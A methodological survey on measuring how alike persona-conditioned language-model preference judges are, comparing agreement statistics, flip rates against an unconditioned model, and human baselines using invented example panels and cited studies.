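# Measuring residual homogeneity among persona-conditioned preference judges

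## Persona-conditioned judges and what it means for them to be too alike

Developers train language models partly on preferences. A person reads a prompt and two candidate replies and picks the better one, and training on many thousands of these choices pushes the model toward the sort of reply people picked. Human choices are slow and expensive, so researchers often have another language model do the choosing. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built an early simulator of this kind, *AlpacaFarm*, and put the price at $6 for 1,000 choices, about a fiftieth of the cost of human annotation.

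A model in this role is called a judge. A persona-conditioned judge is one whose prompt includes a description of a person and tells it to choose as that person would. The description, called a persona or profile, may be a line of demographics or a long list of traits. Some researchers take it from a real participant's questionnaire, and others have a model invent it. An item is a prompt together with its candidate replies, and a label is the choice or rating that a judge gives an item.

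*PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile et al., 2024) provides a testbed of synthetic Americans. One profile describes a 73-year-old woman born in the Philippines, a retired manager who is married, liberal, very open to experience, not very agreeable and fond of gardening. In an invented example, the prompt is "My neighbour's mango tree drops fruit all over my lawn. What should I do?" Reply A suggests a chat over the fence and an offer to share the harvest. Reply B explains the law on overhanging branches and recommends a letter. The judge reads the profile, the prompt and both replies, and returns the label "A". Under the actual prompt in *P-GenRM* (2026), the judge must give a short rationale and then the number 1 or 2 for the better reply.

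The researcher stores the label with the profile and the item as one row of data, then repeats the procedure over many profiles and prompts. This synthetic preference data has several uses. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) uses profiled judges in place of readers to train a model that rewrites fact-checking explanations for each reader. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) spend a limited budget on real labels for some comparisons and fill in the rest with a model's predictions for each profile.

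### What goes wrong when a thousand profiles have one taste

Suppose 1,000 persona-conditioned judges label the same 20 prompts and all make the same choice on each one. The dataset has 20,000 rows but only 20 distinct judgements, each copied a thousand times. A training procedure cannot distinguish these copies from real agreement, so it will treat each shared choice as the consensus of a thousand people. The data also cannot teach a model to adapt to its user, because changing the profile never changes the label.

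Simulated users with different personas can make nearly identical choices. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) reports a test in which simulated users, each with a separate persona, chose where to click first. Across many personas, the average number of different options chosen was 1.16. Adding personas may not help, since Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Chameleon's Limit* that extra personas did not close the gap with human diversity.

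Ding and colleagues measure, for each persona separately, how far the model's predicted preferences are from that persona's own labels, because a good average can hide poor predictions for a few people. They compared policies trained only on model-made labels with policies trained only on true ones. Using true labels for a fifth of the comparisons, with priority for a designated group and for personas with poor predictions, recovered 75 to 86% of the gap in predictive quality between the two. The "true" labels in that training experiment were themselves synthetic, so the result shows that a better source of labels helps, but it is weaker evidence of how far the model-made labels were from real people's preferences. *PLURAL* (2026) provides more direct evidence. For India, preference data generated from invented personas cut a model's error on a test of value alignment by 7%, while the same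 amount of data grounded in real survey answers cut it by 18.1%. Lack of variety is one possible reason for the difference, though the comparison does not isolate it.

Too little variation can also mislead researchers who only want to test a training method. Dubois and colleagues simulated annotators without personas, using 13 combinations of model and prompt and randomly flipping a quarter of the labels during training. They compared this noisy pool with a single GPT-4 prompt and with real crowdworkers. Models trained on labels from the crowdworkers or the noisy pool improved up to a point and then got worse, because they had begun to exploit errors in the learned scoring of replies. Models trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt never showed this decline, so a researcher relying on that prompt would have concluded that optimisation could continue for much longer than it really can.

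In the same experiments, Dubois and colleagues asked people to compare the finished models with a reference model. The model trained on the consistent GPT-4 judge won 50% of its comparisons, and the one trained on the noisy pool won 43%. A judge that hardly varies may therefore be better for training a single, generally good assistant, but sameness is a fault when the labels are supposed to represent different people.

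### Notation

Let j = 1, …, J number the judges in a panel, i = 1, …, I the items, and r = 1, …, R the calls, a call being one run of the model on one prompt. On every item one reply carries the name A and the other the name B, whichever of them the judge happens to see first. The label Y_ijr equals 1 if judge j picks reply A of item i on call r, and 0 if it picks B. The central quantity is

q_ij = the probability that judge j picks reply A on item i.

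Each call is one draw from that probability. A judge with q_ij = 0.9 picks A on about nine calls in ten, but a researcher who runs it once sees only a 1 or a 0. The unconditioned model, which has no persona in its prompt, gets the index 0, so q_i0 is its probability of picking A. For people, h_i is the share of the relevant human population that prefers A on item i. The share among the m_i people who rated the item estimates h_i. A real person may also lean toward a reply without being certain of it. Ding and colleagues define a true preference probability for each individual as well as the model's estimate of it, and they work with almost the same quantity as q_ij, except that they put the persona's index first.

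The definition also needs a clause about the order of the options. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 people who had rated AI replies two years earlier and had them compare four assistants. It also ran GPT-4o through the same experiment once for each person, with that person's profile in the prompt. The order of the assistants was random, so each position should have come top in about 25% of trials. Among the people, the first position came top in 24.1% of trials and the last in 28.6%. Among simulated users who held their own conversations before ranking, the first position came top in 44.9% and the last in 7.2%.

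Position bias distorts any measure of similarity between judges, in a direction that depends on the design. If the order is fixed, judges that all favour the first reply agree for reasons unrelated to content. If the order is random, a judge that always picks the first reply picks A on half its calls and looks undecided. So q_ij here always means the average over both orders. A careful study also records the order used in each call, so that position bias is not mistaken for indecision.

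### Alike compared with what?

Residual homogeneity is the similarity that remains between judges after they have been given different personas. Calling judges "too alike" requires a standard of comparison, and people often confuse the three that are in use.

If judges j and k have nearly equal q_ij and q_ik on item after item, their profiles made little difference to their choices, however different the people described are.

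Comparing each judge with the unconditioned model, q_ij against q_i0, shows whether the persona moved the model off its default. This requires a separate run with the persona removed. Setting all of a persona's preferences to zero does not remove it, because the judge is still playing someone who cares about nothing. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) has 24 profiles with specified priorities, including one that sets every weight to zero, and adds a control with no preference instructions.

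One can also compare the panel with real raters, both as a group (is the panel's share of A votes close to h_i?) and individually (does the judge built from Maria's profile choose what Maria chose?).

A panel can do well on one of these and badly on another. If every persona makes the model prefer the more deferential reply, while the unconditioned model prefers the blunter one, the judges all differ from the default but agree with each other. Judges can also differ from each other and from the default in ways that come from stereotypes. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) raises this risk, noting that a demographic profile may move a judge toward the real group's opinions or away from them. But if 98% of people prefer reply A because reply B is wrong, there is no problem with a panel that unanimously picks A, even though its judges agree with each other and with the default. Whether judges are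 too similar therefore depends on how much we expect people to differ.

Real data show the same split. *The Persona Fidelity Gap* describes language-model personas seeded from the histories of real Amazon reviewers. The personas did well item by item, with a rank accuracy of 0.72 to 0.85. But when the researchers placed them in a common space of tastes, where a similarity of 1 means the same direction of taste, the average similarity within a group was 0.94 to 0.99, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 for matched real users. Kirk and colleagues' panel did well on the group question and much worse on the individual one. When GPT-4o ranked the transcripts of participants' own conversations, its rankings implied overall strengths for the four assistants that correlated at 0.99 with those from the human rankings. But it identified the particular person's favourite only 40.1% of the time, compared with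 25% by chance. People's own ratings matched their explicit top choice 68.8% of the time.

A panel can also match the human vote share when its judges are all alike. Suppose 70% of human raters prefer A. Ten judges who each pick A with probability q_ij = 0.7 will give A 70% of the votes over many calls, even though all ten have the same probability of picking A. Seven judges who always pick A and three who always pick B will give the same share.

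### Four sources of sampling noise

The comparisons above are about probabilities and population shares, which a researcher can only estimate from samples. The most obvious source of error is call-to-call noise, the variation between repeated calls with the same persona and item. Much of it depends on temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. Kirk and colleagues ran their simulated users at 0.1 and *Same Verdict, Different Readers* sets the judge's temperature to zero, which should make repeated answers nearly identical. But a low temperature hides how strongly a judge leans, since a judge with a slight preference for A then picks A every time. It also doesn't remove any dependence on reply order.

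More calls reduce only that noise. The choice of personas also adds noise, because the ten profiles are drawn from some larger pool and another ten might have been more or less alike. So does the choice of items. A set of prompts in which one reply is plainly better will make any panel look uniform, and topic may matter as well. Kirk and colleagues found the greatest loss of variety in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where people had varied most, though this finding concerns the messages their simulated users wrote, not their labels. These two sources add no noise to a claim about these ten judges on these twenty items. They do matter for a claim about a model's profiled judges in general, and even a thousand calls per judge and item will not make up for having only ten judges.

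The last source is on the human side, because few datasets have enough raters per item to estimate h_i precisely. The simulations in *AltRA-Test* (2026) give each item labels from six annotators and vary how many items each annotator handles, from one to all 200. If a population is evenly divided, six raters will split three to three on only 31% of items, and on 22% they will split five to one or agree unanimously. A majority vote hides this problem completely. Dubois and colleagues scored their simulated annotators against the majority of three people, and three people choosing between two replies always produce a majority, even if the population is evenly divided. When each person labels only one item, a rater with unusual tastes also can't be distinguished from one who made a mistake.

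### Four example panels

The metrics are easier to compare on cases where the truth is known, so the rest of the text uses four invented panels. Each panel has 10 judges and 20 items, with two replies per item. On every item, the population of real raters splits 50/50, so h_i = 0.5. Reply A is always the one the unconditioned model picks more often. The order of the replies is random on every call, and none of the judges has a position bias.

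| Panel | How a judge chooses | q_ij | A second call on the same item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default-following | Picks the unconditioned model's favourite 95% of the time | 0.95 for every judge and item | Usually the same label |
| Coin-flip | Picks at random on every call | 0.5 for every judge and item | The same label half the time |
| Fixed-choice | One coin toss per judge and item, then the same choice for ever | 0 or 1, independently for each judge and item | Always the same label |
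| Two-camp | Five judges always oppose the other five | 1 for one camp, 0 for the other | Always the same label |

In the two-camp panel, one camp picks the model's favourite on ten of the items and the other picks it on the remaining ten, so neither camp simply reproduces the model's default. The panel splits five to five on every item. The fixed-choice panel splits evenly only on average, and its ten judges split exactly five to five on a given item about a quarter of the time.

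The default-following panel is a ten-judge version of the thousand profiles with one taste. The coin-flip panel is more awkward. Its judges all have the same q_ij on every item, so the personas have no effect, yet its labels are scattered and its share of A votes is right on average. With one call per judge and item, no statistic can distinguish the coin-flip panel from the fixed-choice panel, because in both cases the data are 200 independent tosses of a fair coin. Distinguishing them requires a second call. The human split is ambiguous in the same way, since 50/50 could mean that two halves of the population have firm and opposite tastes, or that hardly anyone minds which reply they get.

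## How often differently profiled judges agree with each other

The plainest way to compare two judges is to count the items on which they give the same label. With one call per item, so that the index r drops out, the raw agreement between judges j and k is

A_jk = (number of items on which Y_ij = Y_ik) / I.

Researchers usually report the average of A_jk over all J(J − 1)/2 pairs of judges, which is 45 pairs for a panel of ten. Computing this average requires no human data or repeated calls.

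Two judges agree on an item when both pick A or both pick B, so if their choices are independent, they agree with probability q_ij·q_ik + (1 − q_ij)(1 − q_ik). In the default-following panel, this is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 for every pair. In the coin-flip panel it is 0.5, even though the judges share nothing. Any raw agreement figure therefore includes some chance agreement, and statisticians have devised several coefficients to correct for it.

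### Subtracting chance

Cohen's kappa compares two judges:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, A_jk, and p_e is the agreement the pair would reach if each judge kept its overall share of A labels but assigned them to items at random. If judge j picks A on a share a_j of the items and judge k on a share a_k, then p_e = a_j·a_k + (1 − a_j)(1 − a_k). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means the judges agree less often than expected by chance.

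Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to a whole panel. If n_i of the J judges pick A on item i, the share of pairs that agree on that item is

P_i = [n_i(n_i − 1) + (J − n_i)(J − n_i − 1)] / [J(J − 1)].

The average of P_i over the items is again the raw pairwise agreement, and it replaces p_o. The chance term becomes a² + (1 − a)², where a is the fraction of all the panel's labels that are A.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

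α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the observed share of pairs that disagree, and D_e is the share that would disagree if pairs were drawn at random from the pool of all labels. With two possible labels and no missing data, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are almost equal. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that researchers can also use alpha when labels are missing, when annotators have done unequal amounts of work, and when the labels are ratings on a scale.

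### How the correction can hide a collapse

Label A always marks the option the unconditioned model prefers, so each judge in the default-following panel picks A on about 95% of items. The agreement expected by chance is therefore p_e = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. The observed agreement is also 0.905, so kappa is 0.

Now suppose that the researcher had named the replies by their position in the data file, the same for every judge, and that the model's favourite came first on ten items and second on the other ten. The judges make exactly the same choices and still agree 90.5% of the time. But each of them now picks A on about half the items, so p_e falls to 0.5 and kappa rises to (0.905 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.81. Ten near-copies of one judge can score 0 or 0.81, depending on how somebody named the replies. (Recording the position on the judge's screen would be worse still. With the order random on every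 call, two judges' screen positions match half the time whatever they prefer.)

This happens because Cohen's formula calculates chance agreement, p_e, from how often each judge gives each answer, so a lean that all the judges share counts as chance and drops out of the result. The formula then measures only agreement about which items are exceptions, and the default-following judges make their exceptions at random. This correction is reasonable for checking annotators' work, because two people who tick "acceptable" on everything have not shown that they can recognise an unacceptable case. It is wrong for residual homogeneity, because the shared lean is what the researcher wants to measure.

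Kappa also behaves oddly on small samples. On 20 items, a default-following judge makes one exception on average, and about 36% of such judges make none. If exactly one judge in a pair makes no exceptions, kappa is 0 however often the two agree. If neither judge makes any, kappa is undefined (0/0), which would happen to about six of the panel's 45 pairs. Similar problems occur with human annotators. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), in which two annotators checked an automated pipeline's output, reports a kappa of 0.000 in subsets where one annotator gave the common label every time. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 on one rating dimension, although the ratings matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than a point.

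This is called the kappa paradox, and it makes kappas hard to compare even within one study. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), pairs of human annotators choosing the better of two answers agreed on 72.1% of picks, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.421. When the annotators gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether an answer was complete, kappa was almost the same, at 0.411. But they said yes in only 11.8% of cases, and together these two figures imply raw agreement of about 88%.

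Two substitutes for kappa are in use. The prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, is (k·p_o − 1) / (k − 1) for k possible labels. *RupeeBias* (2026) uses it to measure agreement among people who checked translations and found nearly all of them acceptable. With two labels it reduces to 2p_o − 1, which is raw agreement on another scale. The default-following panel therefore scores 0.81 whether A is always the default's favourite or the names are mixed. Gwet's AC1 keeps the form of kappa but sets p_e = 2a(1 − a), which shrinks as the labels become more lopsided. The same panel's AC1 is 0.895 with the first naming and 0.81 with the second. On the completeness verdicts in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, AC1 was 0.846.

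*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which studies panels of language-model judges, reports alpha, the kappa of every pair and the raw percentage agreement together, because safety labels are often nearly all "no". This is a good rule for persona panels too, since kappa can be near zero whether judges agree on very little or on nearly everything, and only the raw percentage distinguishes the two cases.

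### The whole matrix

Average pairwise agreement does not show which judges agree with each other. In the two-camp panel, the 20 pairs of judges from the same camp always agree, and the 25 pairs from different camps never do. Mean agreement is therefore 20/45 = 0.444, the lowest of the four example panels, and Fleiss' kappa is −0.11, the lowest possible value for ten judges. These figures make the panel look like the most varied of the four, although its judges make only two distinct sets of choices.

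| Panel | Mean raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa, A always the default's favourite | Fleiss' kappa, names swapped on half the items | Individual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default-following | 0.905 | 0 | 0.81 | Nearly all agree on 16 or more of the 20 items |
| Coin-flip | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | About 96% agree on 6 to 14 items |
| Fixed-choice | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | About 96% agree on 6 to 14 items |
| Two-camp | 0.444 | −0.11 | −0.11 | Each agrees on all 20 items or on none |

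Printing the J × J matrix of A_jk, with similar judges in neighbouring rows, distinguishes the two cases. The two camps appear as two solid blocks, and the coin-flip panel appears as an even grey. Finding how many distinct judges a panel is equivalent to takes a further calculation.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to the two-camp pattern in real data. Language models compared two coding answers from the point of view of a described user, who was a beginner, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher or an advanced developer. One matchup compared answers from GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model, on 100 short Python problems. With the problems in their original wording, every persona judged the same two answers to each problem. GPT-5.1 won 3% of comparisons for the beginner, 1% for the intermediate learner, 8% for the researcher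 and 91% for the advanced developer.

Those four shares limit how often each pair of judges can have agreed. Leaving ties aside, the beginner and the intermediate learner must have agreed on at least 96% of comparisons, and the beginner and the advanced developer on at most 12%. Average agreement across all six pairs must lie between 49% and 54%. Four judges choosing independently at random would produce a similar average, but here three judges nearly always agree with each other and usually disagree with the fourth.

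It also shows that a persona can greatly change a judge's preferences. However, these profiles were unusually direct about what each developer wanted. The advanced developer's profile specifies "minimal guidance and concise outputs", and the beginner's specifies very clear, well-explained code. A line about someone's age or region gives a model much less information about their preferences.

### Same persona or different personas?

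Itzhak and colleagues also report an overall agreement of 78% with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.39. That figure compares different models judging as the same persona, so it doesn't show whether the personas are alike. Any published agreement figure needs to be checked for which judges it compares, since "inter-annotator agreement" may refer to two models with one profile, one model with two profiles, or a model and a person who share a profile.

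The 2024 PERSONA testbed uses Cohen's kappa to compare two versions of the same persona. To find out which attributes mattered, Castricato and colleagues took one attribute at a time, such as religion, and built 40 personas from three other attributes. They made a copy of each persona with the chosen attribute added, had both versions judge 20 questions, and computed the kappa between them. A low kappa meant the attribute was influential. They concluded that no single attribute overpowered the rest. Because the two versions differ by only one line of description, the kappa measures how sensitive the judge is to that line. It can be high for every attribute even if personas that differ on thirty attributes often disagree.

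For the human check, Castricato and colleagues recruited 80 people to imitate 20 of the personas. Four people played each persona, and each person answered ten questions as a single persona. The majority answer among three of the four served as the human label. GPT-4's kappas with these labels fell mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. On ten questions with balanced answers, a kappa of 0.6 means matching on eight and 0.8 means matching on nine. This comparison is again within one persona, and the humans were also role-playing. It is evidence that GPT-4 and a crowdworker interpret a profile similarly, but not that real people with that profile would choose the same way. The testbed also includes matrices of kappas between different simulated personas, but the written results focus on agreement over the same persona.

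The way the items were made also complicates comparisons between judges. GPT-4 first answered each question without a persona and then rewrote its answer to suit one persona, and Castricato and colleagues counted the rewrite as the preferred answer. When GPT-4 judged as that persona, it picked the rewrite 96% of the time. Because each persona has its own rewrite, two personas never judge the same pair of replies. If the label is "chose the rewrite", two such judges match about 92% of the time with a kappa near 0, as default-following judges do, and this agreement does not show whether their tastes are alike.

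The rewriting prompt also told the model that the person "prefers short answers" and required the new version to be shorter than the old one. A judge that simply preferred shorter replies could therefore pick the "right" one for nearly every persona without reading the profile. The questions in the human check had also gone through a rewriting step, so some of the agreement between people and GPT-4 may come from a cue that both could see.

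### Thirty-one readers of the same stories

A cleaner design gives every persona identical items. Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, wrote 31 personas. Eighteen were practitioners with a method of interpretation, such as a postcolonial critic, and 13 were lay characters, such as a taxi driver and a sixteenth-century pirate. Each persona read an anchor story and two candidates and chose the candidate more similar to the anchor. The personas judged similarity rather than preference, but the label has the same form. The study ran three open models with all 31 personas, ten times per item, at a temperature of 1.

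Upravitelev and colleagues treated each persona as an annotator, took the majority label from its ten runs, and computed Krippendorff's alpha across personas. Alpha was 0.73 on Qwen3-14B, 0.72 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b. It fell to 0.42 when all 93 combinations of persona and model were pooled. In the pooled data, the practitioners agreed with one another less than the lay characters did (0.40 against 0.45), so the profiles had some effect.

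Agreement among these judges depended more on the underlying model than on the persona. Alpha averaged 0.65 between personas on the same model but fell to 0.42 in the pool. About a third of the pairs in the pool share a model, so if the expected disagreement is roughly equal throughout, the pooled value implies an alpha of about 0.31 between personas on different models.

Majority voting makes all of these numbers harder to interpret. If every persona slightly favours the same reply, picking it with probability 0.7, two personas agree on 58% of single calls. If each persona's label is instead the majority of ten calls, with ties broken by a coin toss, each persona settles on the favoured reply about 90% of the time and the two agree on 82% of items. When the favoured reply is A on half the items, voting raises alpha from 0.16 to 0.64, although the personas are no more alike than before. Voting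 can also lower agreement. Two personas with opposite leans, 0.7 and 0.3, agree on 42% of single calls but only 18% of voted labels.

A separate analysis in the same paper allows an estimate of what happened here. It gives kappas between pairs of personas on whether each vote was correct, apparently from single runs. For Qwen, these are 0.37 among practitioners and 0.41 among lay characters; for Gemma, 0.52 and 0.62; for gpt-oss, 0.21 and 0.24. Coding labels as right or wrong raises the chance term, as naming replies after the default does, so the kappas must be converted before being compared with alpha. The third column below converts them, assuming the correct story is A about half the time.

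| Model | Runs that match the persona's own usual vote | Alpha on single runs (estimated) | Alpha after the ten-run vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 82.7% | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 91.6% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 72.3% | 0.24 | 0.49 |

The vote raised alpha least for Gemma, whose personas were the most consistent across runs, as expected if much of the disagreement on single runs was call-to-call noise. A preference dataset with one call per persona and item contains single-run labels, so the third column indicates how varied its rows are. The last column is closer to the personas' underlying leanings.

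Wong and Paritosh (2022) argue in *k-Rater Reliability* that aggregated human ratings are more reliable than individual ones, and that a study should report the reliability of whichever unit it uses. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, the reliability of human grades was 0.571 for a single annotator and 0.802 for the panel's mean.

Upravitelev and colleagues compare their alphas with a human value of 0.33 and conclude that the personas agree with each other at least as much as people do. The human value comes from *SemEval-2026 Task 4* by Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026), who built the dataset. Besides coming from people, it uses one label per person, while each persona had ten tries, and it covers a wider set of items. Hatzel and colleagues collected two labels on each of 1,237 story triples, and the annotators agreed on 831 of them (67%). They released 1,039 triples, which were those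 831 and another 208 that a third annotator had settled. Upravitelev and colleagues used 200 of the released triples.

The first two annotators agreed on 80% of the released items, which would put alpha nearer 0.59. That overstates human agreement because the release favoured items on which people happened to agree, so new annotators would probably match less often. The fair comparison is between 0.33 and 0.59, and the pooled persona value of 0.42 falls within that range.

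The selection of triples also affected agreement among the machine judges. Before showing any triples to people, Hatzel and colleagues discarded every one on which two commercial language models gave the same answer. Personas would very likely agree more on ordinary stories than they did on these.

### Agreement inside groups and across them

Profiles usually describe membership of groups, so one can ask whether judges agree more with their own group than with everyone else. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, developed a way to do this for human raters. They compute Krippendorff's alpha among the members of a group, and then a companion coefficient for pairs made of one member and one outsider. The ratio of the two is the group association index:

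GAI = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else.

An index of 1 means that membership makes no difference. The significance test shuffles the demographic profiles among the raters, keeps the labels fixed, and recomputes the index many times. An observed value is significant if few of the shuffled values are as extreme. Shuffling matters because each rater labels many items and many raters label each item, so the labels are not independent and ordinary tests would find significance too often.

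Among 104 Americans who rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, the method found a GAI of 1.26 for white men (agreement was 0.218 within the group and 0.173 with others) and 0.54 for Asian women (0.073 and 0.134). The Asian women agreed with outsiders more than with one another, so they did not share a point of view on this task. Neither age nor gender alone gave a significant result. In a second dataset, where about 4,300 people from eight world regions rated how offensive social media posts were, most regions showed significant association.

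The same computation works for a persona panel if the attributes in the prompts are shuffled instead of the raters' demographics. If the attributes have no effect, as in the default-following and coin-flip panels, the observed value will look like the shuffled ones. If an attribute matches the two camps of the two-camp panel, only 2 of the 252 ways of choosing five judges from ten would give agreement as high as the real grouping.

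The index is less dependable than the test. In the two-camp panel, alpha is 1 within each camp and −1 across camps, so the ratio is −1. That is below the neutral value of 1 and would suggest no group pattern, even though the panel has the strongest one possible. Small denominators also make the ratio unreliable. The highest value Prabhakaran and colleagues found, 2.2 for raters over 50 from the Sinosphere, comes from dividing 0.137 by 0.061, both close to chance. It is safer to report the two agreement values and leave out the ratio.

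If personas split by politics or gender more sharply than real people do, they will show high agreement within groups and low agreement across them, and the test result will look convincing. Only a comparison with a human panel's values would reveal this stereotyping.

### A human panel on the same items

None of the coefficients has a fixed value above which judges are too alike, because people agree much more on some tasks than on others. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the annotation for 14 published studies. The human coders' alpha averaged 0.61 in the seven studies where they agreed most and 0.28 in the other seven. It was around 0.2 in the safety ratings that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed. A persona panel with an alpha of 0.4 would agree less than the coders in the high-agreement studies, but its alpha would be about twice that of the safety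 raters.

The panel's agreement must be compared with that of real people on the same items. If a share h_i of the population prefers A, two people chosen at random agree on that item with probability h_i² + (1 − h_i)². The example panels assume an even split, so two people agree half the time, and the default-following panel's 0.905 is far too high. If 98% of people preferred A on each item, two of them would agree on 96% of items, and a panel at 0.905 would be slightly less uniform than the public. Even with only a few raters per item, the share of rater pairs that agree estimates human agreement without a separate estimate of h_i.

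The comparison can reverse, with people agreeing more than models, when the human figure comes from easier items. Itzhak and colleagues had six graduate students repeat part of the judging. On problems that kept their original wording, the students agreed with each other 94% of the time and the language models 79%. But the students saw only comparisons chosen to be easy to annotate, on which at least two of the model judges had already agreed. Agreement was lower on the eight comparisons with personalised wording, where longer answers made the task harder.

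*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) comes closer to a fair test. Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini judged which of two assistants a described user would find more satisfying, with "about the same" as a third option, and people recruited online judged the same dialogues by the same criteria. The two models agreed with each other on 74% of pairs, and the human annotators agreed with each other in 47.4% of cases. Some of that 27-point gap will be human carelessness, which would also show up if the same people judged the same dialogues twice. Knowing how often each model agrees with itself would help to interpret the 74% figure.

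People in that study agreed with the model judges more often (59.0%) than they agreed with each other, which the paper presents as support for the judges. Collapsed judges, which give the same answer whatever their persona, would produce the same pattern. If 70% of people prefer reply A, a judge that always picks A agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, while two randomly chosen people agree only 58% of the time. A thousand personas that all picked the majority's favourite would each pass a test of agreement with humans while agreeing with one another 100% of the time.

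## How often persona-conditioned judges repeat the unconditioned model's choice

Judges that agree with one another may all be repeating what the model would have chosen with no profile. Agreement with the default is the share of items on which a judge gives the same label as the unconditioned model:

D_j = (number of items on which Y_ij = Y_i0) / I.

The flip rate is F_j = 1 − D_j. It is not necessarily the share of choices that the persona changed.

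### Flips that no persona caused

If the unconditioned model picks reply A on an item with probability q_i0 = 0.9, two calls with the same prompt both give A with probability 0.81 and both give B with probability 0.01, so their labels match only 82% of the time. A persona that has no effect will therefore still differ from the unconditioned model's label on 18% of calls for this item.

The model's self-agreement on an item is S_i0 = q_i0² + (1 − q_i0)². The excess flip rate subtracts from it the agreement between persona and default:

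E_ij = S_i0 − [q_ij·q_i0 + (1 − q_ij)(1 − q_i0)].

This equals the flip rate minus the flips that the default model would show against itself, and it simplifies to

E_ij = (2q_i0 − 1)(q_i0 − q_ij).

If a persona lowers the probability of A from 0.9 to 0.5, the raw flip rate is 50% and the excess is 32 points. If the persona instead raises the probability from 0.9 to 1, its labels differ from the default's on only 10% of calls, which is fewer than the default differs from itself, and the excess is −8 points. A negative value can therefore be real. It means that the persona made the model choose its usual favourite more reliably. (With few calls, it can also be sampling error.)

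The formula has a worse problem when the default judge is equally likely to choose either option (q_i0 = 0.5). The excess is then zero whatever the persona does, even if it makes the judge pick A every time, yet these are the items where a profile has the most room to affect the choice. The problem can be fixed by also calling the judge twice with the persona, then subtracting the agreement between persona and default from the average of the two self-agreements. The result is (q_ij − q_i0)², which is zero only when the two probabilities are equal.

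Personas change how consistent a model is. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) had language models play a hospital department deciding whether to operate, and varied the character of the department's chair. With no persona, all three runs of a case agreed 50% of the time. An autocratic chair raised this to 85% and an avoidant one to 90%, but Fleiss' kappa did not rise, because these personas pushed nearly every case toward one decision. A raw flip rate against the chair with no persona would combine this bias with the drop in run-to-run variation.

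### Measuring the floor

The floor is above zero even at temperature 0. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four commercial models judge pairs of replies ten times each at temperature 0, with identical inputs. The flip rate for each item was the share of run pairs with different verdicts, including changes to or from a tie. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5 to 10%.

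These flips cluster on close calls. In a pilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 40 of 50 items, and on the other ten about a third of run pairs disagreed. A floor measured on a public benchmark may therefore be far too low for items chosen because people disagree about them.

A low temperature also makes the remaining flips a poor measure of how far a persona shifts the model's probabilities. At temperature 0, a persona that lowers the probability of A from 0.95 to 0.55 flips almost no choices, because A is still more likely, while one that lowers it from 0.52 to 0.48 flips nearly all of them.

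One repeated run is not enough to estimate the floor reliably. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, uses the same definition of excess flip rate to test whether shortcuts that speed up a model change its answers. Rane asked one small model 3,380 questions with known answers. Restarting the unchanged system flipped 1.38% of results between right and wrong, and sending the same questions in a different order flipped 1.72%. But individual pairs of restarts differed on 25 to 62 questions, and when the floor came from the pair that differed least, the test rejected an unaltered system. Rane recommends at least three repeated runs.

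One of his shortcuts, which stores the model's working memory at lower precision, flipped 3.36% of results but moved accuracy by only 0.13 points. Compared with one of the reference runs, it changed 63 answers from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong. Flips can cancel out in the same way in persona studies that report only accuracy. In *SLMJury* (2026), the accuracy of one strong judge, Qwen3-14B, moved by only 0.08% across six personas, but this doesn't show that the judge repeated its default labels.

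Both the persona-conditioned and the unconditioned judges need repeated calls. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) repeats calls for the personas. GPT-5-mini answered 15 survey questions as each of 1,000 people, three times each in separate calls, for 45,000 answers. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) compares lists of recommended brands by their overlap, meaning the share of all brands named in either list that appear in both. Repeating a prompt 30 times gave overlaps of 0.50 to 0.61, and different personas gave 0.22 to 0.35. Runs of the same persona overlapped by 0.42 to 0.51, though with only ten runs per persona. This same-persona range is the fairer baseline, and the overlap between different personas is still below it.

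### Reading the choice from token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the judge must answer with a single letter, the researcher can read the probabilities of the two letters from one call and skip the repeated sampling:

q_ij = p_A / (p_A + p_B).

Here p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the tokens for replies A and B. The researcher calculates this value with the replies in both orders and averages the results to get q_ij, then repeats the procedure with no persona to get q_i0. Comparing q_ij with q_i0 detects a shift such as 0.95 to 0.55 and involves no sampling noise.

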